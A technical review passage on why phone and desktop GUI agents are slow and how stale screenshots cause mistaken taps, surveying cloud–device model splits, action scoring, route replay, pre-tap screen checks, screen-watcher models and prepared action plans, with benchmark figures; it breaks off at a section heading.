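A common compromise leaves the planning to a large cloud model and the routine work to small models on the phone. In *EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o plans the whole task at the start and writes down what the screen should show after each step. One small model carries out the steps, and another checks each new screen against the expected result. The system calls the cloud model again only if a check fails, and then sends it short text descriptions of the screens instead of images.

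EcoAgent took 3.9 seconds per step and completed 25.6% of AndroidWorld tasks. M3A, an agent that calls GPT-4o throughout, took 15.3 seconds per step and completed 28.4%, about three more tasks. EcoAgent averaged 1.9 cloud calls per task, compared with M3A's 13.4, and used 96% fewer cloud tokens. The reduction in cloud calls should carry over to newer models, but steps may take longer than 3.9 seconds on an actual phone, since one call to a 2-billion-parameter model took 8.6 seconds on the Galaxy and EcoAgent uses two such models.

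Other systems start with a model on the phone and switch to a cloud model when a run goes wrong. *OpenPhone* (2025) supports this order by noting that many of the tasks small models fail go wrong only at the final step. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor that detects failing runs and hands them to a cloud model, unless the screen contains something sensitive such as a password. This reduced cloud calls by 42.7%, and the phone's model finished over 40% of AndroidWorld tasks by itself.

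Dividing the work between a local model and a cloud model doesn't always save time. In *CORE* (2025), the local model filters the screen so that the cloud model receives less of it. The cloud model's computing time fell by up to 44%, but the filtering took time, and tasks ran slightly longer overall. Success on one set of tasks fell from 74.1% to 69.2%. The added privacy may justify these losses.

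A narrower split runs only the grounding on the phone and leaves the planning to a cloud model. In *GoClick*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained a grounding model with 230 million parameters that starts answering in 38 milliseconds on a server processor, but they haven't timed it on a phone. With GPT-4o as the planner, a larger version raised the share of correct steps on recorded Android tasks from 27.2% to 48.9%. The benefit is mainly more accurate taps, because the cloud model still has to plan every step. Planners that already ground well would gain less.

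### Scoring a list of actions

V-Droid, the agent that reads only the UI tree, avoids most text generation by turning each decision into a series of yes-or-no questions. A rule-based step first lists every element in the tree that the agent could tap, long-press, scroll or type into. It adds six actions that are always available, such as going back, opening an app or declaring the task complete. The model then receives one prompt per candidate action, asking whether it would help complete the task. The system converts the probability of "Yes" as the first word into a score for each action and carries out the highest-scoring one, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

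V-Droid scores about 50 candidate actions per step on average. It can do this quickly because the prompts are identical except for the question at the end, so the model processes the shared part once and scores many candidates in parallel. Reusing the shared part makes decisions roughly ten times as fast. The model generates text only when the chosen action needs some, such as a message to type. Dai and colleagues report that 12.4% of actions do.

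An ordinary language model is bad at this scoring. Llama-3.1-8B, on which V-Droid is built, completed no AndroidWorld tasks before training. Dai and colleagues trained it on 110,000 pairs, each containing the right action and a wrong one for the same screen. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the right and wrong actions and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the right action's score pulls ahead. In a comparison with less training data, the same base model completed 47.4% of tasks by scoring actions, 35.8% by picking a number from a list and 27.4% by writing out its choice. The scoring version also used a different training method, which may explain part of its lead.

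The finished agent completed 59.5% of AndroidWorld tasks at 4.3 seconds per step. GPT-4 took 3.03 of those seconds to update the agent's notes, while choosing an action and filling in any text took only 0.74 seconds. Writing the notes with simple rules is almost instant and would cut each step to about 1.3 seconds, but it lowered the success rate to 46.1%. With only a list of past actions, the success rate fell to 40.0%.

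V-Droid scored lower in later tests. Park and colleagues replaced the cloud model with the open model Qwen3.5-122B and got 43.6% at 4.0 seconds per step. Dong and Jiang ran everything on a phone, using a 4-billion-parameter model for the notes. The model calls took 10.6 or 13.3 seconds per step, depending on the software, and success was at most 26.2% even on the easy tasks. V-Droid's published speed and accuracy therefore depend on a strong model for the notes and server hardware for the scoring.

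Scoring can also be less accurate. *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a fast scoring model, chose the correct action 9.9 percentage points less often than a conventional model with 7 billion parameters. Its timings exclude capturing the screen, reading the UI tree and carrying out the action, so a full step takes longer.

### Replaying known routes

People often ask for similar things, and an agent that has ordered coffee before shouldn't need to work out the way to the order page again. *MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) describes AgentRR, which stores past runs as a tree. Each node is a screen, and each branch records an action and the tasks that used it. When a new task reaches a known screen, two small models estimate whether its next action is the same as an earlier task's. If so, AgentRR repeats that action without calling the main model.

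Before repeating a tap, AgentRR checks whether the content at the stored position has changed. If so, it discards the stored action and calls the main model. If it still repeats a wrong action, the next screen usually doesn't match the record, so the main model takes over and typically goes back.

In tests with evenly spread requests, AgentRR replayed 30% to 60% of actions. When 80% of requests fell on 20% of the tasks, which is closer to how people use phones, it replayed 60% to 85%. More than 99% of the replayed actions were correct, and complex tasks such as shopping ran two to three times as fast. But even at 99% accuracy, a task with 15 replayed actions would have about a one-in-seven chance of containing a wrong one, and the agent can't undo a sent message by going back.

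The speed-up also depends on how slow the model was, because the phone still needs time to carry out a replayed tap and settle. Replaying 70% of the actions of the Qwen3-VL-8B server agent from the first table would only cut its average step from 5.6 to about 3.6 seconds, even if the checks took no time.

A stored route often fits a new task except for one detail, such as the name to search for. *DeltaReplay* (2026) therefore decides step by step what to reuse, repeating a stored step only if the screen matches, the target is still there and the step contains nothing specific to the old task. The paper points out that replaying the whole route would enter the old name, and discarding it would waste the steps that still apply.

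PastForward reuses the model's earlier work but leaves the decisions to the model. It guesses the next few words of an answer from similar past answers, and the model checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than generating them one at a time. While an app is loading, PastForward also starts work on the screen it expects, and discards that work if a different one appears. On the Galaxy this cut the step from 10.9 to 6.7 seconds, while success went from 19.4% to 18.1%, well within the normal variation between runs. The gain is smaller than AgentRR's, but a bad guess wastes only computing time. Bad guesses are also common, as repeating an action on a matching screen led to the same next screen only 52% to 59% of the time in Park and colleagues' data.

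### Taking fewer steps

Skipping a step saves the time taken by all six of its parts. At 14.7 seconds per step, skipping five steps saves 73.5 seconds. An agent can skip steps by opening an app by name instead of looking for its icon, or by using the shortcuts that some apps offer to particular pages.

Shorter routes can be less reliable, though. In tests on popular Chinese apps, Zhang, Feng and colleagues saw GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro type whole requests into the search box, including details such as departure times. In apps with AI-powered search, this skipped most of the steps and often worked, but completion rates dropped sharply in apps without it.

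Some extra steps are also worth the time they take. When Dai and colleagues trained V-Droid to undo its own mistakes, its average run grew from 10.3 to 11.6 steps, and its success rate rose from 52.2% to 59.5%.

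## Keeping a tap valid when the screen changes

Even a fast agent acts on a screen that is a few seconds old. *AndroidDaily* describes an agent that had to open a particular cinema's page in a commercial app. The agent found the cinema in a list and correctly worked out where to tap. But before the tap landed, the app inserted an AI-generated answer that pushed the cinema down the screen, so the tap hit a different item and opened the wrong page.

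The agent then needed extra steps to get back, each of which takes time and carries the same risk. According to *AndroidDaily*, apart from timeouts on long tasks, delay made the three strongest general-purpose models fail mainly through displaced taps like this one.

### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured how long Claude Opus 4.6 took to click after looking at the screen in ten desktop tasks. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Timing stopped when the agent sent the click, so the true gap was slightly longer.

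Phone agents have similar gaps. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source Android agents ten times on each of three tasks. The table shows each agent's shortest and longest average gap.

| Agent | Shortest task average (s) | Longest task average (s) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM | 4.18 | 5.18 |
| MobiAgent | 5.50 | 5.58 |
| mobile-use | 9.90 | 11.19 |
| Droidrun | 10.95 | 11.98 |
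| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96 | 15.43 |

The agents didn't all use the same model, so the table doesn't show which design is fastest. But most agents' averages varied little from task to task, so a developer can get a usable average for a particular agent from a few dozen timed runs.

Several seconds is long enough for an ordinary interruption to change the screen. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an agent decides to send a message, a phone call comes in, and the tap answers the call instead. A malicious app could also exploit the delay by changing the screen on purpose.

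Delay does much less harm when the screen stays still. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances to AndroidWorld's tasks and tested eight open-source agents. Delayed, dropped or frozen actions generally lowered success the least, because an agent that saw no change on the screen tapped again. If the first tap was only delayed, though, tapping again could repeat a payment. Changes to the look or layout of the screen, such as larger text or a rotated display, lowered success most consistently. The agents aimed at where a control would normally be, missed, and often repeated the same tap.

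Those misses can look like stale taps in a log, but they are grounding errors. The agent's screenshot already showed the new layout, so a faster model wouldn't prevent them.

It's hard to say what share of all failures stale taps cause. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to screen information that was out of date, didn't exist or didn't match the live target. The category also covers errors other than stale taps, such as an agent trying to tap element 70 on a screen where it had detected only 66.

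### Four events and four ways to fail

The length of the gap doesn't show where in the gap things went wrong. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, therefore break each response down into four events:

- Change: something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
- Observation: a capture of the screen reaches the agent.
- Commitment: the agent fixes its action and can no longer revise it.
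- Receipt: the app receives the action.

Changes can happen at any point relative to the other three, which leads to four kinds of failure:

- Missed: the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it. A banner with a login code might come and go between two screenshots.
- Stale: a newer observation is available before commitment, but the agent still acts on the older one.
- Invalidated: the action is right at commitment, and the screen changes before the app receives it.
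- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed, for instance when a "skip" button has gone.

In the earlier sections, "stale action" covers both the case Chen and Wang call "stale" and the one they call "invalidated". Their distinction is useful because the two cases need different repairs. They illustrate this with two failed attempts to click a notification, each taking 400 milliseconds from observation to receipt. In one, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it vanished before the agent committed, but the agent's latest capture still showed it, so the agent needed a fresher capture.

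Most phone agents take one screenshot per step and then wait for the model, so they have no newer screenshot to use, however long the model takes. To correct a pending tap, an agent must keep capturing the screen during that wait and have some way to use the new captures in a decision already under way. Fixing a late action requires a faster response or one prepared in advance.

### Separating slow answers from wrong ones

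To find out which of these problems an agent has, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a test environment that can run the same task under three conditions.

In Paused, the task stops while the agent thinks. In Live, the screen and the task both continue. Replay shows the agent the same changing screens as Live, at the same times, but still accepts the response that was right at the start.

If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing screens are causing its errors. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, it can handle the changing screens, but its action arrives too late to fit the current one. An ordinary live test can't distinguish these two problems. AndroidWorld, for example, keeps the phone running while the agent chooses an action, but according to Chen and Wang, its scoring doesn't account for when the action arrives.

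ChronotopeGym has five tasks, each with a different kind of change:

- Disappearing Notification: click a temporary button before it vanishes.
- Moving Balloon: click a balloon that drifts or jumps.
- Expiring Authenticator Code: type a four-digit code that the app may replace at any moment.
- Displaced Button: click "Continue" on a form, where a banner may appear and push the button down.
- Reversing Trading Signal: buy, sell or wait according to a fixed rule, while the signal may flip.

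Displaced Button most closely resembles the cinema example. An agent had to pass the Paused version of a task before it entered the timed tests, so the results below exclude agents that couldn't do the task at all.

Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, completed every Disappearing Notification trial in Paused and Replay and none in Live. It identified the right button each time, but failed in Live because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted only four.

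On Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal, success also fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, although the agent's answers arrived before the deadline. The balloon drifted at 8 pixels per second, and the agent clicked where it had been. The trading signal flipped after two seconds, before the agent acted, so its order followed the old signal.

Chen and Wang then tested whether the screenshot's age caused the misses. They kept the times of the model call, the commitment and the receipt fixed, and changed only which capture supplied the balloon's position. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks always missed when they were based on the first capture and always hit when they were based on the latest capture before commitment, even though the agent was no faster.

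### Keeping, restarting or updating an action

When the screen changes while the model is working, an agent can carry on with its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the decision and correct only the detail that has changed.

Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, captures the screen continuously while the model works. When the model proposes an action, Chronotope compares it with the latest relevant capture. If the action still fits, Chronotope sends it. If only a position or a typed value is out of date, Chronotope replaces it without calling the model again. If the action no longer makes sense, Chronotope calls the model again for a new decision. The model can also leave the position open from the start, and Chronotope then fills it in just before sending the action.

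The table compares the three responses by the number of successes in 100 trials. All rows except the last are for Qwen3.8-27B. A dash means Chen and Wang report no result.

| Task and change | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 s | 0 | 99 | 100 |
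| App replaces the code once, after 2 s | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button after 2 s | 0 | – | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Balloon drifts at 8 pixels/s, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | – | 69 |

Restarting when a screenshot was out of date worked almost every time if the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the tap always succeeded without a restart and always failed with one, because the second model call took so long that the balloon moved out of reach again.

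That is encouraging for phone agents, because many changes in phone apps are of that kind. For example, an advert loads and moves the list down, but nothing else changes. In those cases a restart mainly adds delay. Chen and Wang measured up to 6.1 extra seconds per restart, compared with a median of 1.2 milliseconds for an update. Five restarts would therefore lengthen a 25-step task by up to half a minute.

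Updating a tap's position doesn't help when the decision behind it is out of date. When the trading signal flips from "buy" to "sell", correcting the position of the "buy" button only makes the agent more likely to place the wrong order. Similarly, in the film task, a showing could sell out while the agent is about to book it. The agent would then have to choose again, even if the row hadn't moved.

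### How far a target can move

Whether an old position still works depends on the target's speed, the delay and the target's size. A tap on a steadily moving target hits if

v × t ≤ r

where v is the target's speed, t is the time from the screenshot that supplied the position to the tap's arrival, and r is the distance from the point the agent aimed at to the target's edge, in the direction opposite to its movement. If the agent aims at the centre, r is half the target's width.

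If the model takes about as long to respond to the balloon as the 5.3 seconds it took in the notification task, the balloon drifts 5.3 pixels at a speed of 1 pixel per second, 10.6 pixels at 2 and 21.2 pixels at 4. The original click hit at the two lower speeds and missed at the highest, so r should lie between 10.6 and 21.2 pixels.

The restart results narrow down r. The second call works from a newer screenshot, so only the drift since that screenshot counts. At 2 pixels per second, a further 6.1 seconds gives a drift of 12.2 pixels. Every click after a restart missed, while the original click still hit at a drift of 10.6 pixels. On these figures, r would be about 11 or 12 pixels, though it could be somewhat larger if the newer screenshot was already a few seconds old when the second call began.

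The same arithmetic may explain why restarting did no harm at 1 pixel per second. The agent restarted only after the balloon had moved 6 pixels. The balloon had moved about 5.3 pixels by the time the first answer was ready, so the agent probably never restarted.

Phone layouts tend to jump rather than move gradually, so when they move matters more than how fast. In the invented log of the film task, the advert moved the *Harbour* row by 160 pixels. If the rows are 160 pixels high and the agent aims at the middle, the distance to the row's edge, r, is 80 pixels, so the tap misses whenever the advert loads between the screenshot and the tap.

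Suppose the advert is equally likely to load at any moment in the ten seconds after the screenshot. With AutoGLM's shortest average gap of 4.18 seconds, the chance of a miss is about 42%. With the desktop average of 6.51 seconds, it is about 65%, and with a gap of more than ten seconds, the agent is certain to miss. If the agent refreshes the position a tenth of a second before the tap, the chance falls to 1%. Halving the model's delay would also help, but much less.

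### Tapping an element instead of a position

An agent can avoid some of these misses by naming the element it wants rather than a point on the screen. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference in ten open-source browser agents, using nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. The changes it studied are ordinary, such as an advert on the *Forbes* homepage loading over the spot where the agent is about to click.

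When the layout changed, agents that clicked at coordinates failed, while those that acted on a page element often succeeded because the click followed the element to its new place. If the element had disappeared, the action typically failed with an error instead of clicking something else. Agents can recover from an error much more easily than from landing on the wrong page.

An agent that reads the page's structure still lacks this protection if it clicks at coordinates. Midscene, one of the ten agents, works this way, and it failed like the agents that work from screenshots. The phone agents Droidrun and AppAgent have the same weakness. According to Qian and colleagues, both read the UI tree, pick an element and then tap the coordinates of its centre. If the element moves before the tap, the tap misses it.

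Android's accessibility service lets an agent send a click directly to an element. However, Android apps often reuse the same row object for different entries as a list changes, so the agent should first confirm that the row still has the expected text. Direct clicks also don't work on controls that are missing from the accessibility tree.

Naming the element also doesn't help when the element's meaning changes. In one of the browser cases, the agent may buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. It sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price then rises to $700 while the "buy" button stays in the same place. One-time passwords cause a different problem, because a slow agent can submit an expired code, request another and let that one expire too. No agent design in the study prevented either kind of failure.

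### Checking the screen just before the tap

A more general safeguard is to look again immediately before acting. Xu's version for desktop computers, called PUSV, takes a new screenshot once the agent has chosen where to click and compares it with the old one. It runs these checks in order:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Below 0.92, it cancels the click.

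2. It compares the rest of the screen. If more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness, it cancels the click.

3. It looks through the list of open windows for new ones with words such as "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

All of this takes less than a tenth of a second. In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and a staged, visible change to the screen, Xu found that the checks stopped every click. The checks had to be combined because comparing the square around the click point misses a banner in the corner of the screen, and comparing the rest of the screen misses changes inside that square.

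The second check matters most for the film task. Rows in a list look alike, so if the tap falls on an empty part of a row, the square around it could look nearly identical before and after the list moves. But the titles and times elsewhere on the screen will have moved. Reading the row's text from the UI tree would be a more direct check, if the app provides it.

A second call to a large model would be a poor substitute for these simple comparisons. Xu estimates that it would add about five seconds per action, nearly as long as the gap it is supposed to guard against.

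The checks caught almost none of the changes that left no visible trace, such as a button that looks the same but now does something else. They could also stop the agent too often. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without a staged change, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 10% per click. At that rate, more than 90% of 25-click tasks would be interrupted needlessly at least once.

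Phones may well be harder in this respect than the desktop Xu used. On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, 0.2% is a patch of about 72 by 72 pixels, and a playing video or rotating banner would easily change more than that. A developer would have to choose new thresholds for phones and probably ignore areas that are always moving. The check should also be stricter for a payment button than for a "back" button.

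Jiang and colleagues take a different approach in the browser. Once the agent observes the page, their system records any elements that appear or disappear and any changes to text, important labels or size. If it has recorded nothing by the time the agent is ready to act, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system cancels the action and alerts the user.

This can catch changes that comparing screenshots might miss, such as a single changed digit in a price, which may affect too few pixels to cross Xu's threshold for the whole screen. But this method could block nearly every action on a page that updates constantly. Android's accessibility service can notify an agent when a window's content changes, so a similar record is possible on phones, though it would depend on what the app reports.

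### Why some changes still get through

No check removes the gap completely, because the agent can't freeze the app between checking and tapping. It misses any change that happens after the last capture. Jiang and colleagues put the remaining gap in the browser on the order of a hundred milliseconds, compared with seconds without the check. Chen and Wang also note that a change after Chronotope's last check can still invalidate the action.

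If adverts load at random moments, a window that short makes a miss rare. But even a rare miss matters when the agent can't undo the action, so it should still check the result afterwards.

When a check fails, the agent also needs a rule for what to do next. Alerting the user every time would defeat the purpose of a phone agent. Chen and Wang's results suggest that the agent should first look for the same target again and update the tap if only the target's position has changed. If the target is gone, or if a price or time that the decision depended on has changed, the agent must decide again. A limit on repeated attempts would keep it from waiting forever on a screen that never settles.

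### How far the results apply to phones

Chronotope's near-perfect scores come from tasks that each involve one known kind of change. Task-specific software finds the balloon again or reads the new login code. A phone agent would need to find any target in any app within a fraction of a second. Chen and Wang mention using another model for this, but that would add some of the delay that updating is meant to avoid. UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached only 69% with updating, so the method also doesn't work equally well with every model.

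Chronotope did much worse on a broader test. It completed 41 to 49 of 100 standard tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks with timed changes, depending on how much history it kept. Keeping the last click accurate evidently doesn't solve most of what makes those tasks hard.

Some of Chronotope's advantage also comes from speed. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, it responded 6.9 times as fast as Agent S3, an agent that makes separate model calls to review its progress and locate targets. Chronotope succeeded every time whether a notification stayed up for 16 seconds or eight, while Agent S3 succeeded 88% of the time at 16 seconds and never at eight. Most of the time saved came from generating less text, and only a small part came from moving the control software onto the graphics processor. A developer could therefore get much of this benefit by shortening the model's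 answers, without adopting the rest of the system.

None of the experiments on updating or checking took place in commercial phone apps. Chen and Wang used simulated tasks with models on a local processor, Xu used a virtual desktop computer, and Jiang and colleagues used web browsers. *AndroidDaily* used real phones and commercial apps. It recommends lightweight checks that handle screen changes without running the whole model again, but didn't test any.

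## Deciding when to look and preparing for brief prompts

A check just before the tap protects an action the agent has already chosen. It can't make up for a screenshot taken while the page was still loading or after an important message had disappeared.

An agent that takes one screenshot per step sees nothing between screenshots. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts that interval at three to five seconds for computer agents. The phone agents timed in the previous section averaged between four and 15 seconds just to get from screenshot to tap. Android's brief pop-up messages, called toasts, stay on screen for 2 or 3.5 seconds, according to a survey of such time limits in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026). A toast such as "Payment failed" can therefore appear and disappear between screenshots. Giving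 the model several past screenshots doesn't help, because those were also taken at the end of a step.

### Why no fixed pause suits every screen

After each action, agents typically pause for a fixed time before taking the next screenshot, but developers don't agree on how long. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks.

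An agent that looks at the screen too soon after acting may mistake a half-loaded page for the finished one. If it waits too long, it wastes time and can miss a message that its tap caused. For example, if a tap immediately brings up a two-second toast, an agent that waits five seconds before looking will always miss it.

In *WaitLens*, the study of Meituan's app testing, loading times varied widely across 468 taps on low-end phones with slow connections. Half of the screens were ready within 6.97 seconds, but five took longer than Meituan's fixed pause of 20 seconds. Pauses took up 42.3% of the measured time, and 62.9% of that pause time came after the screen was ready.

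The researchers also replayed 3,868 recorded interactions from Meituan's daily testing to compare shorter pauses. The last row of the table shows their alternative, a small model that decides when the screen is ready.

| Wait after each action | Screenshots taken too early (%) | Average wait after the screen was ready (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.13 | 17.96 |
| 10 s | 2.25 | 8.03 |
| 5 s | 8.04 | 3.27 |
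| 3 s | 13.16 | 1.47 |
| 2 s | 23.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 s | 71.79 | 0.07 |
| Until the model finds the screen ready | 15.64 | 0.90 |

In these recordings, a three-second wait looks like a fair compromise, but on the slow phones it would have been too short for more than half of the taps.

The researchers trained the small model, which has 2 billion parameters, on recordings of loading screens. It checks the screen up to four times a second. Each time, it receives the current screenshot, the one from before the action and up to four recent ones, and labels the screen "ready" or "not ready". The agent continues after two "ready" labels in a row or after 20 seconds, whichever comes first.

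Whether this beats a fixed pause depends on how much harm an early screenshot does. Su and colleagues write the expected cost of a fixed pause as

E[max(0, t − T)] + c × P(T > t)

where t is the length of the pause, T is the time the screen takes to settle, and c is the time the agent loses by acting on an unfinished screen. The first term is the average idle time, and P(T > t) is the chance of looking too early.

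By this measure, the small model saves 0.57 seconds of idle time per step compared with a three-second pause, but it takes the screenshot too early 2.48 percentage points more often. It saves time overall only if an early screenshot wastes less than about 23 seconds (0.57 ÷ 0.0248). Repeating one step usually takes less time than that, but cancelling a wrong order takes much more. However, the three-second pause does this well only because it was chosen in hindsight to fit the recordings.

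Some of the model's mistakes came from pages that showed a header before the main content. Other pages looked complete before a price or a shop's status changed, so a shopping agent could act on an old price. Qwen3.8-Max, a larger general-purpose model, judged only 59.6% of the test screens correctly, compared with 86.1% for the small trained model. Replayed recordings can't show whether better timing helps agents complete more tasks.

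*PrecogUI* (2026) describes a lighter routine for Android that handles blank screens and slow loading with safe retries and short waits, such as 200 milliseconds.

### NightWatch: a second model that watches the screen

Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, replaces the fixed pause with a watcher, a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters that monitors the screen. The watcher also runs while the agent is reasoning. NightWatch leaves the agent's own model and instructions unchanged.

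Simple software compares ten frames per second and calls the watcher when enough pixels have changed, or about once a second if the screen is still. The watcher then answers some of 16 fixed questions. They include whether a new dialog has appeared, whether something is still loading, and whether the element the agent is about to tap is still there. None of the questions refers to a particular app. The watcher gives each answer as a probability, and fixed rules determine what happens next:

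- Interrupt: if the probability of a new dialog, error or page reaches 0.5 while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch stops the reasoning and the agent starts again from the current screen. Adverts and animations don't trigger this if the watcher recognises them with a probability of at least 0.6.
- Cancel: if, just before the action, the probability that the target has gone, changed or been covered reaches 0.8, NightWatch discards the action. A new dialog has the same effect.
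- End the wait: after an action, the agent normally looks again once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, the probability that it has settled is at least 0.99 and the probability that it is still loading is below 0.5. The wait never exceeds ten seconds.

NightWatch allows at most two interruptions and two cancellations per step, so a page that keeps changing can't hold the agent up forever.

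The hardest judgement is whether a still screen has finished loading, because a page can stop moving halfway through. Su and colleagues trained the watcher to tell the difference using recordings, in which they labelled a screen as settled if nothing significant changed in the following second. On OSWorld, NightWatch spent 113.1 seconds per task outside the agent's model calls, compared with 179.8 seconds for a version that simply waited for the pixels to stop changing.

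### What NightWatch gains

The main comparison used 100 OSWorld tasks and an agent running on a large model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash. NightWatch cut the time outside model calls by 33%, from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task. Its success rate was 68.0%, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary agent, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Total time per task fell by only 8%, from 666 to 615 seconds, because model calls took up most of it.

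Timing improved more clearly. The share of steps based on a screen that was still changing fell from 9.6% to 2.6%. The share of steps in which the screen changed between the screenshot and the action fell from 17.4% to 8.3%, though many of those changes would have been harmless.

Su and colleagues also used DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks by Li and Shi in which the important information changes or disappears between screenshots. The tasks involve live dashboards, rotating adverts, brief notifications, videos, phone calls and games. In one, a page shows a series of error messages and the agent has to report the third code. The agent looked after 6.5 seconds, when only two codes had appeared. Another message came up while it was reasoning, so NightWatch interrupted the agent, and the next screenshot showed the third code.

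On the 49 tasks that don't need sound, NightWatch raised success from 39.5% to 44.2%. That gain is uncertain because results varied by four to five points between runs, and when Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary two-second pause inside their own software, success was 33.3% instead of 39.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded 34.7% of the time both with and without NightWatch.

Dashboard tasks accounted for the largest share of the gain, though less than half, and success on them rose from 70.4% to 81.5%. Success on tasks with brief notifications fell from 36.7% to 33.3%, so NightWatch didn't help with the messages that single screenshots tend to miss. Of the 49 tasks, 21 failed in every run of both methods. On these 21, the model took 9.1 seconds per step to generate its answer, and restarting it on a newer screen didn't speed this up.

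In the same tests, Xu's pre-tap check from the previous section scored 33.3% with the large model, below the ordinary agent. It lost the most on dashboards and notifications. The check compares pixels, so it can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the tap.

Running a watcher on a phone may be hard. Su and colleagues used a server graphics card, which took about 0.3 seconds to check whether the screen had settled. A phone would have to match that speed or constantly upload screen images, including private ones.

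### Saving frames for the next step

A simpler method records what happens between screenshots and shows it to the model later. Li and Shi call theirs the Agent-Computer Observation Interface, or AOI. It samples the screen about three times per second and saves up to five frames per step, skipping any in which less than 1% of the pixels have changed. The model receives the saved frames with its next regular screenshot. AOI also transcribes speech. The model writes a short note about what is new on the screen, and the note stays in the agent's history after the images are removed.

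The notes matter when no single screenshot shows all the information the agent needs. In one task, a page rotates through five customer reviews, and the agent has to count how many contain the word "excellent". It can note each review as it appears, then count the matches.

On DynaCU-Bench, AOI raised success for all nine models in the main comparison, by 9 to 48 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 38% to 82%. Li and Shi added the parts one at a time to see where those 44 points came from:

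| Added for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain (points) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One screenshot per step | – | 38 |
| Better-organised input, including a list of page elements | 19 | 57 |
| Saved frames | 1 | 58 |
| Transcribed speech | 6 | 64 |
| Written notes | 18 | 82 |

The saved frames barely helped until the model also described them in words. When the model had both speech and notes, removing the frames lowered the score by ten points. How AOI chose the frames made little difference. Five methods, from random choice to a separate image model, all scored between 56% and 58%, so a developer can use the method that needs the least computation and focus on the notes.

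More images can make an agent perform worse. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45% with the full system and 57% without the saved frames. Li and Shi found that extra images made its actions less accurate, whatever the images showed. Most models also did worse at games, because handling the extra information slowed each step.

Su and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested AOI on the 49 tasks without sound and removed the list of page elements. AOI scored 37.4%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary agent. They used a different model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that much of AOI's benefit comes from speech and better-organised input, and that a phone agent working only from screenshots would benefit less from AOI.

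### Writing the response before the prompt appears

An agent can read a prompt from saved frames, but by then it may be too late to respond. In *AndroidLens*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a common example from tests of agents on long tasks in commercial phone apps. To leave some apps, the user has to confirm quickly, typically by pressing "back" again while a short message is on screen. Agents often failed to do this. Cao and colleagues blame slow models and a limited choice of actions, but don't report how often it happened.

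If a message lasts two seconds and the agent needs at least four to respond, a better screenshot won't help. The agent has to know what it will do before the message appears.

Dong and colleagues tested this idea with a method called Adaptive Anticipatory Policy Trees. While the screen is quiet, the model writes a short list of conditions, each with an action and a deadline. In their main test, the agent knows that a prompt will ask for one of three keys, but not which one or when. It prepares three branches:

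- if the prompt asks for F12, press F12
- if it asks for Enter, press Enter
- if it asks for Esc, press Esc

When the screen changes, the same model processes the new image and names the matching branch. In one trial this took 24 tokens and about a quarter of a second. Software then carries out the stored action, so the model doesn't need a new plan. If no branch matches or the deadline has passed, the software takes no action and the model plans again.

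### How long a prepared plan has to last

A prepared plan must stay valid until the model could have a new one ready. Dong and colleagues express this as

T ≥ L₉₅ + M

where T is how long the plan stays valid, L₉₅ is the time within which the model finishes 95% of its plans, and M is a safety margin. Their model's L₉₅ was about 1.9 seconds and they chose a margin of 0.5 seconds, so a plan had to last at least 2.4 seconds.

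The same figure indicates how much quiet time the agent needs before a prompt. With half a second or one second to prepare, it failed all 42 trials because the prompt arrived before the plan was ready. With two seconds it succeeded in 36 trials, about as many as an ordinary agent, and with four seconds in all 42. Since two seconds was enough in most trials, 2.4 seconds is better seen as a safe minimum than as a sharp threshold.

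A slower model's plan has to stay valid for longer. If a phone agent's L₉₅ were ten seconds, its plan would have to stay valid for 10.5 seconds with the same margin, and few apps stay predictable that long in the middle of a task.

### Where prepared actions help

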